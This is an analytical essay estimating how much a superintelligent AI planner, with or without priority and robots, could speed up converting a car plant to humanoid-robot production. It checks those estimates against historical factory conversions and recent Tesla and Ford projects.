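### Trials of guided assembly

If the AI tells workers exactly what to do, as in *AI 2027*, they may not need to learn much. The closest evidence comes from trials of augmented reality, which displays instructions on or over the workpiece.

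In *Comparative Effectiveness of Augmented Reality in Object Assembly*, Tang, Owen and colleagues (2003) compared four ways of showing 75 people how to build a model from toy bricks: a printed manual, instructions on a monitor, the same instructions in a headset, and 3D instructions that appeared in the right place on the model. The 3D instructions reduced errors by 82%, mainly because people stopped building on earlier mistakes.

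In a more realistic test at Boeing, trainees assembled a section of aircraft wing with 30 parts in 50 steps. Those using augmented reality took 35% less time than those using ordinary drawings and documents, so they were about 1.5 times as fast. The number of inexperienced trainees who got it right the first time rose by 90%. These figures come from *Why Every Organization Needs an Augmented Reality Strategy* (Porter and Heppelmann, 2017). At the time, Heppelmann ran PTC, which sells augmented-reality software.

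Both trials tested people who were new to the task. *Working with Augmented Reality?* (Funk, Bächler and colleagues, 2017) describes a longer trial at an industrial workplace. Over 11 working days, a projector showed workers each step on their bench, and every participant used it for at least three full days. The instructions helped untrained workers learn but slowed the experts down.

Guidance of this kind therefore seems most useful in the first days of a new line, when everyone is a beginner. These systems followed fixed instructions, but a superintelligent planner could also stop prompting workers who no longer needed help, notice a loose connector before someone covered it, and explain an unusual repair to a technician. No trial has yet measured how much these abilities would help on a complete production line.

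### Could AI-directed workers make ten times as much?

Davidson and Hadshar of Forethought estimate that AI could raise total physical output about tenfold by directing human workers, before robots replace them. They multiply three gains. More productive workers double output, better-run organisations triple it, and people who move from office jobs into manual work double it again. The product is 12, which they round to 10, and they say they are uncertain about each figure.

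The estimated gain from better workers is based on studies in which the best workers in a firm produce 1.5 to 2 times as much as the average. Differences in pay also support this estimate, since American labourers earn between $13 and $26 an hour. On an assembly line, however, fast workers still have to wait for the next unit. The company could give each of them more tasks and employ fewer people, but output would rise only if the machines sped up too. The Boeing result suggests a gain of about 1.5 times for beginners, while Funk and colleagues found no gain for experts.

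The tripling from better organisation assumes that AI brings average firms up to the level of the top ones. A plant at the 90th percentile of a typical American manufacturing industry produces only about 50% more than the average plant from the same inputs. A threefold gap is more plausible for output per worker, because leading firms often have more machines per worker, but better advice doesn't supply those machines. Leading firms may also employ better workers, in which case part of the gain has already been counted. A company that is already among the best has less to gain.

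The doubling from extra workers could be too low for robot factories. American manufacturing employs about 13 million people, out of a workforce of roughly 160 million. If AI took over most office work, a few favoured industries could recruit far more than twice their present staff. These recruits would still need machines to work with. A plant that runs one shift could add two more and triple its output with the same equipment, but a plant already running three would have to wait for new equipment.

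If workers and organisation each raised output by a factor of 1.5 and extra shifts doubled it, total output would rise 4.5-fold. That would be a very large change for an economy, but suppliers would also have to deliver 4.5 times as many parts. A conversion would not become 4.5 times faster, because extra installers can speed up a job only until they run out of floor space, and they can't make a die cool faster or wear out a test gear in fewer hours.

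### Robots in place of trained workers

Robots have a great advantage over trainees because a company can copy what one robot has learned to all the others. Their abilities are improving quickly. *Gemini Robotics 2.5* (Parada, 2026) introduced Google DeepMind's most capable model for controlling robots in November 2026. The company tested it at Mercedes-Benz plants in Kecskemét, Hungary, and Sindelfingen, Germany, using Apollo 2, a humanoid made by the Texas company Apptronik. The robot picked metal brackets out of bulk bins in the order the production line needed them and put them into sorted containers. It succeeded 96% of the time, according to 科创板日报's *谷歌，上线最强机器人模型* (2026). Apptronik's chief executive said the model improved markedly after a few weeks of extra training and lost little performance when it moved to the real line.

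This is useful factory work, and a robot can save labour without being perfect. If Apollo handled one bracket a minute, it would fail about once every 25 minutes. If a person could fix each failure in one minute, one worker could look after ten robots and be busy less than half the time. Failures matter more if nobody notices them. If each container held 20 brackets and nobody checked them, only 44% of the containers would be completely correct.

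Google DeepMind did not disclose how many attempts the test included, how long it lasted or how fast the line ran. The number of attempts matters because 48 successes out of 50 would be compatible with a true success rate from 86% to over 99%, while 4,800 out of 5,000 would put it within about half a percentage point of 96%.

The result is weak evidence about whether robots could commission or repair a line. The robot was repeating one task, sorting brackets, after weeks of training on it. A technician may face a different fault every hour, and has to reach into a cramped machine, work out which part has failed, free a stuck bolt and put everything back together. Results on other tasks were also uneven. According to 智东西's *谷歌端出最强机器人VLA！奔驰车间实测，干活成功率96%* (2026), the new model closed a toolbox lid in 93% of attempts and swept rubbish into a dustpan in 52%, while the previous model had managed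 neither task.

Putting things together seems to be harder for robots than taking them apart. Humanoid.guide's *Google DeepMind demonstrates Gemini Robotics 2 humanoid control* reports that an earlier model succeeded in 92% of attempts to unscrew a light bulb but only 36% of attempts to screw one in. A repair robot with similar abilities would often open a machine and then fail to close it. But such a weakness can disappear quickly, as the jump from zero to 93% on the toolbox lid shows, so these figures are a poor guide to what robots will do in two years.

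Companies are preparing to use humanoid robots more widely. Apptronik has opened a 90,000-square-foot site in Austin to collect training data from real tasks (Abdullahi, *Apptronik Debuts New Apollo 2 Humanoid, Launches 90,000-Square-Foot ‘Robot Park’*, 2026). The logistics company GXO plans to put up to 1,000 Apollo robots in its warehouses over four years if trials succeed (Robotics & Automation News, *GXO and Apptronik plan rollout of up to 1,000 humanoid robots*, 2026). At that pace, people will still be running most production lines when the first large wave of conversions begins, unless robots improve much faster than GXO expects.

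### How automation delayed the Model 3

Tesla started making the Model 3 in July 2017 and planned to reach 5,000 cars a week by the end of that year. Production began slowly, according to Tesla's quarterly reports, and reached 5,031 cars in the last week of June 2018, six months late.

| Quarter | Model 3 cars made |
|---|---|
| July to September 2017 | 260 |
| October to December 2017 | 2,425 |
| January to March 2018 | 9,766 |
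| April to June 2018 | 28,578 |

Much of the trouble came from machines that were supposed to replace people. At Tesla's battery factory in Nevada, an automated line that assembled battery modules worked so badly that engineers had to rewrite its software and rebuild some of its equipment. At Fremont, Tesla removed a complicated network of conveyors that never worked properly. A robot meant to place fibreglass mats on the battery packs could not pick up the mats reliably. Engineers eventually tested cars with and without the mats, found no difference in noise, and stopped using them.

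In April 2018 Musk wrote that excessive automation at Tesla was his mistake and that "humans are underrated". Tesla put people back on some of the jobs. In June it added an assembly line in a large tent outside the factory. The new line relied more on manual work, and Musk said it had taken three weeks to build.

If the original plan was realistic, these problems stretched Tesla's ramp-up from about five months to eleven. A planner that avoided them would have been roughly twice as fast, though perhaps no faster than an experienced carmaker that automated less. It would probably have tested the mats before anyone designed a robot to place them, which required no superhuman insight. Predicting that a particular gripper would fail to hold a soft mat is harder, and a workbench trial might still have been the quickest way to find out.

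The safest approach for a robot factory is to start with people at the stations that are hardest to automate, and to perfect the machines beside the line. At a million robots a year, these workers would cost less than $10 per robot. Twenty tasks like the 87-second one described earlier would need 60 stations, and covering them every hour of the week would take 240 workers in four crews. At $40,000 each, they would cost $9.6 million a year.

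## The fastest factory conversions on record

Companies have sometimes converted factories in a hurry, with plenty of money and no help from AI. These projects show how much delay people can already remove from a schedule, and so how much is left for a superintelligent planner to remove. Most are famous for how soon they produced their first unit, but high output often came a year or more later.

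### American car companies in the Second World War

American companies kept making civilian cars until February 1942, two months after the attack on Pearl Harbor. In December 1940 Walter Reuther, a leader of the car workers' union, had proposed using spare capacity in car plants to make 500 military aircraft a day. Executives replied that few of their machines were suitable, and the industry built more than 3 million cars in 1941. So some of the delay before 1942 was a choice that faster engineering would not have changed.

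One of the clearest conversions was at General Motors, which in January 1942 assigned five East Coast plants to a new division, Eastern Aircraft, to make the Wildcat fighter and the Avenger torpedo bomber. Grumman had designed both and was already building them. It sent GM complete aircraft with temporary screws in place of rivets, so GM's engineers could take them apart and see how the pieces fitted together. The first GM Wildcat flew at the end of August, about seven months after the decision. But the division finished few aircraft that year, and delivered most of its roughly 13,000 in 1944 and 1945.

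One of the most famous wartime projects was a new tank factory that Chrysler agreed in August 1940 to build and run on farmland outside Detroit. Within two weeks the Army switched to a new tank, the M3, so Chrysler put up the building while Army engineers were still designing the tank. The first one was ready in April 1941, eight months after the contract. The plant set its monthly record of almost 900 tanks in December 1942, 28 months after the contract, and by then it was making the M4 Sherman instead.

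Workers began clearing the site for Ford's Willow Run plant in Michigan in spring 1941, and the Army accepted the plant's first complete B-24 bomber in September 1942. By the end of that year the plant had finished only 56. It reached its target of a bomber an hour in spring 1944, about three years after clearing began.

Another company, Consolidated, was already building the B-24, but Ford redrew it for mass production and made hard steel dies instead of the softer ones aircraft companies normally used. Steel suited very long runs, but the Army kept asking for design changes that could turn finished dies into scrap. The plant's workforce also grew to about 40,000 in open country with too little housing, and many workers soon quit. A good planner might have avoided both problems by starting with soft dies and spreading the work over several towns, as Ford eventually did with some of the subassemblies.

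Denain and Rivière compare how fast national output grew before and after such surges in demand. The doubling times below follow from their growth rates.

| Product | Yearly growth before | Yearly growth after | Doubling time after |
|---|---|---|---|
| US fighter planes, Second World War | 1.25 times | 2.8 times | 8 months |
| US tanks, Second World War | 2.57 times | 4.47 times | 6 months |
| Soviet tanks, Second World War | 1.32 times | 1.91 times | 13 months |
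| US synthetic rubber, Second World War | None | 4.65 times | 5 months |
| US and EU artillery shells, war in Ukraine | None | 1.7 times | 16 months |

Synthetic rubber grew fastest because it started from almost nothing, and it still took four years to become an industry. All these rates include new plants and extra shifts as well as conversions, so they don't give the time needed to convert one factory.

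### The wartime machine-tool shortage

Car plants were full of machine tools, but many of the tools could do only one job, such as boring a particular engine block. Companies that switched to making weapons needed different machines, and they all ordered them at about the same time as the new arms plants did.

American machine-tool builders sold about $200 million of machines in 1939 and about $1.3 billion in 1942. Sales grew 6.5-fold in three years, or about 1.9-fold a year, though part of the increase came from higher prices. The builders worked longer hours and passed work to other companies. The government also placed "pool orders", which guaranteed payment for standard machines before any particular factory had asked for them. This removed the risk that normally stops builders from starting early.

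Officials tried to manage the queue by giving urgent orders a priority rating. So many orders received the top rating that it lost much of its value, and officials had to create higher ratings. In late 1942 they announced a plan to ration steel, copper and aluminium directly among the military programmes.

A superintelligent planner would have allocated the machines much better, because it could have compared what every plant needed and when. Some plants received machines months before they could use them, while others waited. The planner would still have had too few machines in 1941. The shortage eased in 1943, about three years after rearmament began in earnest, once most arms plants had their equipment and new orders fell.

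### Ventilators in 2020

Two car companies switched to making ventilators much faster than anyone had switched to making tanks or bombers. In March 2020, as Covid-19 filled American hospitals, GM offered to help Ventec, a small company near Seattle that made a few hundred ventilators a month at most. GM's purchasing staff found sources for about 95% of the roughly 700 parts within days. They set up production in a GM electronics plant in Kokomo, Indiana, and the first ventilators reached hospitals on 17 April, a month after GM and Ventec first spoke. GM completed the government's order for 30,000 by the beginning of September.

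Ford worked with GE Healthcare on a simpler ventilator that runs on air pressure and needs no electricity. Its designer, a Florida company called Airon, had been making about three a day. Ford announced the plan on 30 March, started production in Michigan about three weeks later, and reached 50,000 ventilators on 28 August, eight weeks after its original target of 4 July. Once production started, Ford averaged nearly 400 a day, more than a hundred times Airon's rate.

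The companies started with working designs and suppliers who already made most of the parts. Regulators relaxed their rules for changes to approved ventilators, and workers could assemble the machines by hand at benches, without large dies or presses. BYD had similar advantages when it built its mask machines. Even so, both orders took about five months to complete, and the first wave of the epidemic peaked in April, before most of the ventilators were ready.

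### Ford's Louisville plant

Ford is converting its assembly plant in Louisville, Kentucky, to make the Fathom, an electric pickup. It announced the project, which will cost nearly $2 billion, on 11 August 2025 (Schreiner 2025, *Ford’s new EV strategy includes nearly $2 billion investment in Kentucky factory*). The plant closed in the third week of December (Kothari 2025, *Ford’s Historic Louisville Assembly Plant To Shut Down For EV Transformation*).

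Ford quickly removed the old equipment from its Louisville plant. *Ford Fathom on Track* (Newcomb, 2026), an article on Ford's own website, reports that only an empty shell remained by February 2026. Crews hauled out 25,000 tons of equipment in more than 2,600 truckloads, then poured concrete over 230,000 square feet of floor, according to *Ford Converts Louisville Plant For The $28,000 Fathom Electric Truck* (Kothari, August 2026). According to a correction in that article, Ford first said the conversion was finished in less than a year, then said it was still under way.

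By December 2026 the plant had been closed for almost a year and had yet to build a truck for sale. As of August, Ford planned to start building prototypes there with production-qualified parts in the first quarter of 2027, and customers' trucks later that year. Lee (2026) reports in *Ford Built 5,000 Fathom Castings, But None Will Reach Customers* that the company had made more than 5,000 large castings for the Fathom by late October, all for prototypes. Ford (2026) announced that its Michigan battery plant shipped its first cells to Louisville in November, also for prototypes.

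These dates contradict Denain and Rivière's figure of 8 to 10 months for the Louisville conversion. They published it in April 2026, when the plant had been closed for only four months, so it can't have been a measured result. If Ford keeps to its plan, the first of these prototypes will be built 12 to 15 months after the closure, and the first truck for sale 15 to 24 months after it. Louisville was the example behind their estimate of 6 to 10 months for a full American retool, so that estimate now looks too optimistic for a plant that changes this much.

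Ford is changing its production method as well as the product. Workers will build the front, the rear and the battery section of each truck on three separate lines and join them near the end. Some of them spent months practising at a Ford site in Allen Park, Michigan, so training went on while the plant was empty. Ford expects the new method to cut assembly time by 15% compared with the plant's old models. Ford could have kept more of the old method if it cared only about speed, and nothing suggests that it treated the project as an emergency.

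### Tesla's Fremont line

Tesla has moved faster in replacing its Model S and Model X line with one for Optimus robots, a change it announced in January 2026. The company bought equipment in advance, including a production line from Germany and dozens of smaller lines for actuators, batteries and other components, according to 财联社. Lambert (2026) reports in *Tesla ramps Optimus to hundreds a week, but the robots can't generalize* that Tesla also moved workers and engineers from those cars to the robot, and dozens more from the Model Y.

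Lambert, citing The Information, reports that output rose from a few dozen robots a week during small-batch testing in the second quarter to several hundred a week in August. If the August robots came from the new line, Tesla roughly met Musk's four-month target for the changeover, but the company hasn't confirmed this in its updates.

By December 2026 the line was making several hundred robots a week, a few per cent of the eventual target of 20,000. Managers were aiming for more than 1,000 a week by the end of the year, on a continuous automated line. Suppliers were struggling to maintain quality at higher volumes, and some parts arrived misaligned. The robots were not yet the version that Tesla plans to sell, which has to pass stricter durability tests. Lambert reports that Tesla intends to have 10,000 to 20,000 of them practise tasks to produce training data, so it has a use for robots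 that customers would not accept.

Ford's Louisville plant will need at least 12 months between its last car and its first prototype with production parts. Going by Tesla's dates, the Fremont changeover took at most five and a half months, so Tesla was at least twice as fast on this measure. The comparison is unfair to Ford, because Tesla converted only one part of a working factory to make a much smaller product, and its early robots had to meet a lower standard than Ford's prototypes.

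Starting with an existing building probably also helped. Tesla is putting up a new building for Optimus in Texas, and in April Musk expected production there to begin around summer 2027, according to Alvarez. That would be about a year after Fremont.

### Fast builds in Shanghai and Memphis

Two other projects often come up in arguments about how fast a determined company can build. Neither converted a factory from one manufactured product to another.

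Tesla broke ground for its Shanghai car plant in January 2019 and made trial cars eight months later. By around the end of 2019, it could make more than 3,000 cars a week. Measured from July 2018, when Tesla signed its agreement with the city, reaching that rate took about 17 months.

Shanghai shows that a company can build, equip and start a large car plant in about a third of the two years or more that Denain and Rivière give for most Western countries. It is weak evidence about preparing a new product, because the plant made the Model 3, which Tesla had been building in Fremont, California, since 2017. Tesla had already been through the difficult ramp-up there and could copy what worked. The Shanghai plant also imported many parts at first and began making its own battery packs only in late December.

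In 2024 Musk's AI company xAI turned a former Electrolux appliance factory in Memphis into a data centre with 100,000 Nvidia processors. Musk said this took 122 days. Other companies had told xAI to expect 24 months, six times as long. xAI then doubled the number of processors in another 92 days.

Memphis is good evidence about installation, but xAI did not have to make dies or approve new gears, because Nvidia and the server makers had already designed, tested and mass-produced everything in the racks. Crews can connect thousands of identical server racks in parallel, and a rack that fails doesn't stop the others. The local grid could not supply enough power in time, so xAI bypassed the delay by bringing in gas turbines on trailers, which led to a long dispute about pollution.

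### The cases compared

The months in this table run from the event in the first column.

| Case and start of the clock | First finished unit | Later output | What already existed | What people compressed | What still caused delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chrysler tank plant, contract in August 1940 | 8 months | Almost 900 a month after 28 months | An earlier tank design | Construction, which overlapped with design | Machine tools, a new tank |
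| Ford Willow Run, site clearing in spring 1941 | About 17 months | One bomber an hour after 3 years | A bomber in production elsewhere | Construction | Dies, design changes, housing and staff |
| GM Eastern Aircraft, decision in January 1942 | 7 months | Thousands a year after about 2 years | Car plants, proven aircraft | Design | New tooling, unfamiliar work |
| GM and Ventec, first contact in March 2020 | 1 month | 30,000 in total after 5½ months | Approved ventilator, suppliers | Purchasing, approval, training | The last few parts, ramp-up |
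| Ford and GE Healthcare, plan announced in March 2020 | About 1 month | 50,000 in total after 5 months | Approved ventilator, a components plant | Purchasing, approval, training | Ramp-up |
| Ford Louisville, announcement in August 2025 | 20 to 28 months to first sale (planned) | None yet | Building, workforce | Removal, training | New production method, prototypes |
| Tesla Fremont, announcement in January 2026 | 6 to 9 months, not for sale | Full rate after at least 21 months (planned) | Building, workforce, earlier robots | Removal, installation | Hands, gears, supplier quality |
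| Tesla Shanghai, groundbreaking in January 2019 | 8 months | Over 3,000 cars a week after about 12 months | The Model 3 and its suppliers | Construction, installation | Local battery packs |
| xAI Memphis, start of work in 2024 | 4 months | Twice as many processors after 7 months | Building, finished servers | Installation, power supply | Grid connection |

### Luck and forgotten failures

These projects are a biased sample because people remember them for being fast. Suppose 100 equally well-run conversions have a median length of 12 months, and luck spreads them so that about two-thirds take between 8 and 18 months. If the logarithms of the durations follow a normal distribution, the fastest of the 100 will typically take about 4.4 months, 2.7 times faster than the median, even though its managers did nothing better than the others. A planner could arrange some of this luck, such as having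 a second supplier ready when the first one fails, but some of it is chance, such as a difficult component working on the first attempt.

Less famous cases give a better idea of the range. During the Second World War, the US Navy had Goodyear and Brewster build the Corsair fighter alongside Vought, which had designed it. Goodyear, a maker of tyres and airships, built about 4,000, while Brewster, an experienced aircraft company, built 735 before the Navy ended its contract in 1944. Both companies were building the same design under wartime pressure, so most of the gap probably came from management and labour relations.

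Conversions of car plants have failed too. In 2019 Lordstown Motors bought a closed GM plant in Ohio to make an electric pickup. It started commercial production in September 2022 and filed for bankruptcy in June 2023, after building fewer than 100 trucks. A lack of money and customers caused much of the trouble, and a superintelligent planner would not automatically have either.

The 2020 ventilator programmes also had failures. The British government ordered 10,000 ventilators from Dyson, which designed a new model within days, but testing and approval took longer than the emergency allowed. A month later the government decided it no longer needed the machines, and none reached a hospital. A British consortium that mostly scaled up existing designs delivered more than 13,000 ventilators by early July.

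The fastest conversions were also those for the simplest products. If each part has a 99.9% chance of being ready on time, as assumed earlier, all 700 parts of a ventilator would be ready on time in about half of cases, but all 10,000 parts of Optimus almost never would. The Ukrainian drone workshops had this advantage too, since a small drone has few parts and most of them were already on sale.

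### How much delay people removed

On an optimistic reading, ordinary schedules contain a lot of unnecessary delay. Shanghai was about three times faster than a typical Western plant, and Memphis was six times faster than the estimates xAI had received. GM found suppliers for hundreds of ventilator parts in days, when purchasing departments often take months. Human managers achieved these speeds by overlapping steps that companies usually do in sequence, paying for speed, and making decisions the same day. If a superintelligent planner only brought every project up to this standard, most conversions would be much shorter.

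Part of this gain, however, came from the conditions people worked under. In wartime the government could order companies to stop making cars and pay for tools that might never be used. In 2020 suppliers gave ventilator parts priority over everything else. Denain and Rivière point out that robots able to do most manual work could create a larger economic incentive than any of these emergencies did. They also note that wartime governments had unusual power to redirect whole industries. A planner with neither that authority nor a very large budget would get less cooperation from suppliers.

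The sceptical reading starts with how long complex products took. The first GM Wildcat, the first Chrysler tank, the first trial car in Shanghai and the first robots on the new Fremont line all arrived after roughly six to nine months, although the four periods are measured from different starting events. Only much simpler products, or equipment that someone else had already made, appeared sooner. High output of the tanks and aircraft took two to three years, even during a world war. Tesla's Shanghai factory reached high output in one year, building a car that the company already knew how to make.

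Some of the remaining delays came from human decisions rather than physical limits. At Willow Run, decisions to change the bomber ruined dies, and poor planning left too little housing. A superintelligent planner could probably have prevented much of both problems. It could also have allocated the wartime machine tools better. At Fremont, by contrast, Tesla had a willing workforce, an existing building and an owner in a hurry, but in December 2026 it was still testing the robot's hands.

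## Recalculating the schedule and testing the claims

The original 80-week schedule used invented durations. The evidence for each stage now supports better estimates, although several are still guesses. The new schedule is for converting one car plant to make 5,000 robots a week, or 260,000 a year, which is about the number of cars a large plant makes. The robot is an improved version of a humanoid that already works, with grippers instead of complex hands. The schedule starts with the decision to convert the plant and ends when the plant reaches 5,000 robots a week.

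| Stage | Old figure, weeks | New figure, weeks | Range, weeks | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Design | 16 | 16 | 12–52 | Judgement, with Tesla's year of trouble with hands as the high end |
| Supplier qualification | 44 | 44 | 26–81 | Published approval times at the low end, a 304-day life test at the high end |
| Equipment fabrication | 36 | 35 | 18–52 | A 30-week die and five weeks at sea, with robot cells at the low end |
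| Installation | 12 | 12 | 6–23 | Judgement |
| Debugging | 10 | 10 | 6–20 | Judgement |
| Ramp-up | 6 | 36 | 22–48 | Tesla's plan for the Model 3 and what happened |

Ramp-up is the only large change. The 36 weeks is a guess, about midway between the five months Tesla planned for the Model 3 ramp-up and the eleven months it took. The table omits training because it still fits easily alongside the other work.

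The critical path runs through design, equipment, installation, debugging and ramp-up, and takes 109 weeks, or 25 months. The total would be 66 weeks if every stage took its shortest time and 201 weeks if every stage took its longest.

Tesla's Fremont factory provides a rough check on the new schedule. Musk was already planning a line for a million robots a year in October 2025, according to Tesla North's *Tesla Q3 2025 Earnings Call* (2025), three months before he announced the end of the Model S and Model X. Counting from October, the first robots came off the line after 10 to 12 months, and large-scale production will take at least 24. The new schedule has the first saleable robot after 17 months and full output after 25. The match between the two totals is partly luck, because Tesla's early robots were not for sale and its line is meant to make four times as many robots as the one in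 the schedule. Tesla also plans to change the robot during the ramp-up by fitting a new AI chip around April 2027, according to 易's *Optimus开始生产，马斯克却给人形机器人降温了* (2026).

### Three cases for one plant

In the first case, a superintelligent planner works with today's staff and suppliers. In the second, the plant also goes first in every queue and the authorities waive approvals. In the third, the plant has all of this and capable robots that work day and night, on site and at its suppliers.

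Each sum in the table gives thinking, queue, process and trial time, in that order. All figures are in weeks. The split within each stage and most of the savings are based partly on judgement.

| Stage | Ordinary staff | Planner alone | Planner with priority | Planner with priority and robots |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Design | 4 + 0 + 4 + 8 = 16 | 0 + 0 + 2 + 4 = 6 | 0 + 0 + 1 + 4 = 5 | 0 + 0 + 1 + 3 = 4 |
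| Supplier qualification | 14 + 15 + 4 + 11 = 44 | 0 + 9 + 4 + 9 = 22 | 0 + 2 + 4 + 5 = 11 | 0 + 1 + 4 + 4 = 9 |
| Equipment fabrication | 1 + 23 + 8 + 3 = 35 | 0 + 12 + 4 + 1 = 17 | 0 + 3 + 4 + 1 = 8 | 0 + 1 + 4 + 1 = 6 |
| Installation | 0 + 7 + 4 + 1 = 12 | 0 + 4 + 3 + 1 = 8 | 0 + 0 + 3 + 1 = 4 | 0 + 0 + 2 + 1 = 3 |
| Debugging | 6 + 1 + 1 + 2 = 10 | 0 + 1 + 1 + 2 = 4 | 0 + 0 + 1 + 2 = 3 | 0 + 0 + 1 + 1 = 2 |
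| Ramp-up | 10 + 12 + 6 + 8 = 36 | 0 + 12 + 6 + 6 = 24 | 0 + 4 + 6 + 6 = 16 | 0 + 3 + 4 + 5 = 12 |
| **Decision to full output** | **109** | **59** | **36** | **27** |
| Total for the easiest and hardest products | 66–201 | 35–100 | 22–64 | 17–50 |
| Speedup | – | 1.8 | 3.0 | 4.0 |

Thinking takes up 21 of the 109 weeks on the ordinary critical path, or 19%. If the planner removed those weeks and changed nothing else, the conversion would take 88 weeks, a speedup of only 1.24 times. Queues account for 43 weeks, about twice as many as thinking.

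The planner working alone does better than 1.24 because it also saves time in the other weeks. It halves the prototype rounds, cuts die tryout from seven rounds to two, and sends the dies by air. It also halves the wait at toolmakers by moving work to less busy shops, though that saving is uncertain because few shops can handle the largest dies.

When the plant's orders have priority, the toolmakers start on them almost at once. Waiving approvals lets suppliers ship parts after the production trial, while the life test continues. Of the 36 weeks that remain, 29 are physical process or trial time.

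Robots then save another 9 weeks, mostly by working through nights and weekends, when people would have stopped. This case is circular, because the first plants to make capable robots can't already have many of them. Tesla doesn't expect to deliver Optimus to other companies until around the end of 2027, according to 易.

Equipment and installation stay on the critical path in the first two cases, but the suppliers have only 3 weeks of slack when the planner works alone and 1 week when it has priority. When it also has robots, both chains take 9 weeks, so speeding up only one would not shorten the schedule.

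Clearing the building could also become critical to the schedule. The new machines arrive 13 weeks after the decision with priority, and 10 weeks after it with robots. Tesla's crews needed 46 days to remove the old line at Fremont. 台灣產經新聞網 reported that this included breaking out concrete pits, and that workers had then begun laying steel reinforcement for the new floor. If the floor took another three to five weeks, removing the line and laying the floor would take 10 to 12 weeks in total. A company in a hurry would therefore have to stop making cars almost as soon as it decided to convert, whereas on the ordinary schedule it could keep selling them for most of a year.

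财联社 gives about four months for removing the Fremont car lines and installing the new equipment, but its report appeared only two months after the last cars were finished. Either four months was the planned time, or crews had started work on some parts of the line while others were still in use. A planner could extend this kind of overlap.

Past projects suggest that these results are ambitious but not absurd. The fastest human projects for complicated products took about six to nine months to produce a first unit. The planner working alone would produce its first saleable robot within that range, after 35 weeks, or eight months. With priority it would need 20 weeks, and with robots 15, both faster than any of those projects.

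### Which durations matter most

The next table changes one assumption at a time and recalculates the total, in weeks.

| Change | Planner alone | Planner with priority | Planner with priority and robots |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 59 | 36 | 27 |
| The company waits for a 304-day life test | 93 | 76 | 68 |
| Ramp-up takes twice as long | 83 | 52 | 39 |
| The design needs 20 more weeks, for example to fix the hands | 79 | 56 | 47 |
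| The wait for the plant's own dies and machines doubles | 71 | 39 | 28 |
| The planner needs as many prototype and tryout rounds as people do | 69 | 45 | 35 |
| Debugging takes twice as long | 63 | 39 | 29 |
| The plant's own dies and machines never wait | 56 | 35 | 27 |
| Ramp-up takes half as long | 47 | 28 | 21 |

The life test matters most, but it is also the easiest delay for a company to avoid, by using proven gears or accepting the risk of a recall. If the gears are new and a failure could hurt people, nearly a year of testing could exceed all the time the planner has saved elsewhere.

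Ramp-up takes more than 40% of the schedule in all three cases. The evidence for how much a planner could shorten it is weak, because nobody has run a production line with anything like a superintelligence in charge. The allowance of 20 extra weeks for design is modest, given how long Tesla has struggled with robot hands.

Doubling the wait for dies adds 12 weeks when the planner works alone but only 3 when it has priority. Removing that wait saves at most 3 weeks, because the suppliers then become the slowest chain. Debugging has little effect. A perfect programmer saves about six weeks compared with ordinary staff, but after that there is little debugging time left to remove.

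The planner's ability to learn from fewer trials saves 8 to 10 weeks in each case. Without that ability, the speedup would still be 1.6 from the planner alone and 2.4 with priority.

### When many plants convert at once

Making a million robots a month, or 12 million a year, would take 46 plants of this size, and those plants can't all be first in the queue.

Suppose each conversion needs $200 million of dies, machines and other tooling, so that 46 plants need $9.2 billion. In the earlier example, North American toolmakers could handle $10 billion of work a year, and carmakers already used $8.3 billion of that. Equipping the 46 plants would take the toolmakers 48 weeks if they dropped all their other work, but more than five years if they used only their spare capacity.

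Even with every toolmaker working only on robots, the last plant would wait 48 weeks for equipment instead of 8, so its conversion would take 5 + 48 + 4 + 3 + 16 = 76 weeks. A sensible planner would finish the plants one after another, so the first would still take 36 weeks and the middle one 52. If buying from Asian toolmakers as well doubled the capacity, the last plant would reach full output in week 52.

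Gears are a more serious limit. The world makes enough planetary reducers for about 500,000 humanoids a year, so two plants would use all of them. The expansions planned for 2030 would supply fewer than eight plants. Making 12 million robots a year would take 24 times today's output of reducers.

| How fast reducer output grows | Time to grow 24-fold | Time to grow 6-fold |
|---|---|---|
| 2.2 times a year (tenfold in three years) | 4.0 years | 2.3 years |
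| 3.1 times a year (thirtyfold in three years) | 2.8 years | 1.6 years |
| 10 times a year | 1.4 years | 9 months |

Denain and Rivière consider the first two rates plausible if demand surged. The third matches EYOU's target for joints in 2026. But EYOU can buy gears from other companies, while the gear industry as a whole would need more gear-cutting machines and perhaps more buildings for them. *The AI industrial explosion part 1* gives six months as current best practice for building a large factory, and three to six months as plausible with robot crews working around the clock.

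The last column shows what happens if the planner chooses a wheeled robot that needs only a quarter as many reducers. This saves between seven months and almost two years, more than the planner could save by scheduling the toolmakers better. When many plants are converting, the choice of product is probably the planner's most important decision.

Chips might run short as well. In the discussion below *The AI industrial explosion part 1*, one reader argues that advanced chip-making may be too complex to expand quickly, even with huge spending. Binder replies that chip production is a small share of the capital such an economy needs, and that companies can make up for long lead times by building more capacity. That reply applies to an economy that has already adjusted to making robots, but the first 46 plants would have to buy chips from today's factories, so the objection is stronger for them.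 Another reader suggests that robots could use older kinds of chip, which would be much easier to make in large numbers, for many of their simpler functions.

### Testing the forecasts

The reply to Todd allows a week for planning and six months for execution, by the end of which factories are making a million robots a year. In the original example, 64 weeks of non-design work would have to fit into 26, a speedup of about 2.5. With the longer ramp-up, that work takes 93 weeks, so the required speedup is 3.6.

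The planner working alone needs 53 weeks after design, twice the time allowed. With priority it needs 31 weeks, and the five-week overrun is well within the error of these estimates. With robots it needs 23. The forecast is therefore optimistic but possible for a single plant.

Building a million robots a year would take four plants, which would need twice the world's present output of planetary reducers within half a year. American synthetic rubber production doubled every five months during the Second World War, so this might just be possible in an emergency. Six months later, the same forecast reaches a billion robots a year. That would require a further thousandfold increase, or a doubling every two and a half weeks, and nothing in the schedule for existing machines supports that rate.

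Todd's claim of **two to ten times faster** counts robot labor as well as planning, so the fair comparison for one plant is the fourfold speedup with robots. A tenfold speedup would mean finishing in 11 weeks, but the ramp-up alone takes 12. Even with no queues, the process and trial time on that path totals 23 weeks, which would limit the speedup to 4.7 times.

Todd also measures the gain against what has been possible historically, a harder test than comparison with an ordinary project. The fastest complicated conversions took six to nine months. Compared with those, the planner reaches its first saleable robot 1.3 to 2 times faster with priority and 1.7 to 2.6 times faster with robots. These figures support only the bottom of Todd's range.

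People might expand the whole industry's reducer output 24-fold in 2.8 to 4 years during a surge. A planner that achieved tenfold growth every year would take 1.4 years, which is two to three times faster. But building a billion robots a year would require about 2,000 times today's reducer output. At tenfold growth a year, reaching that output would take 3.3 years, longer than the six months to two and a half years that Todd's figures imply.

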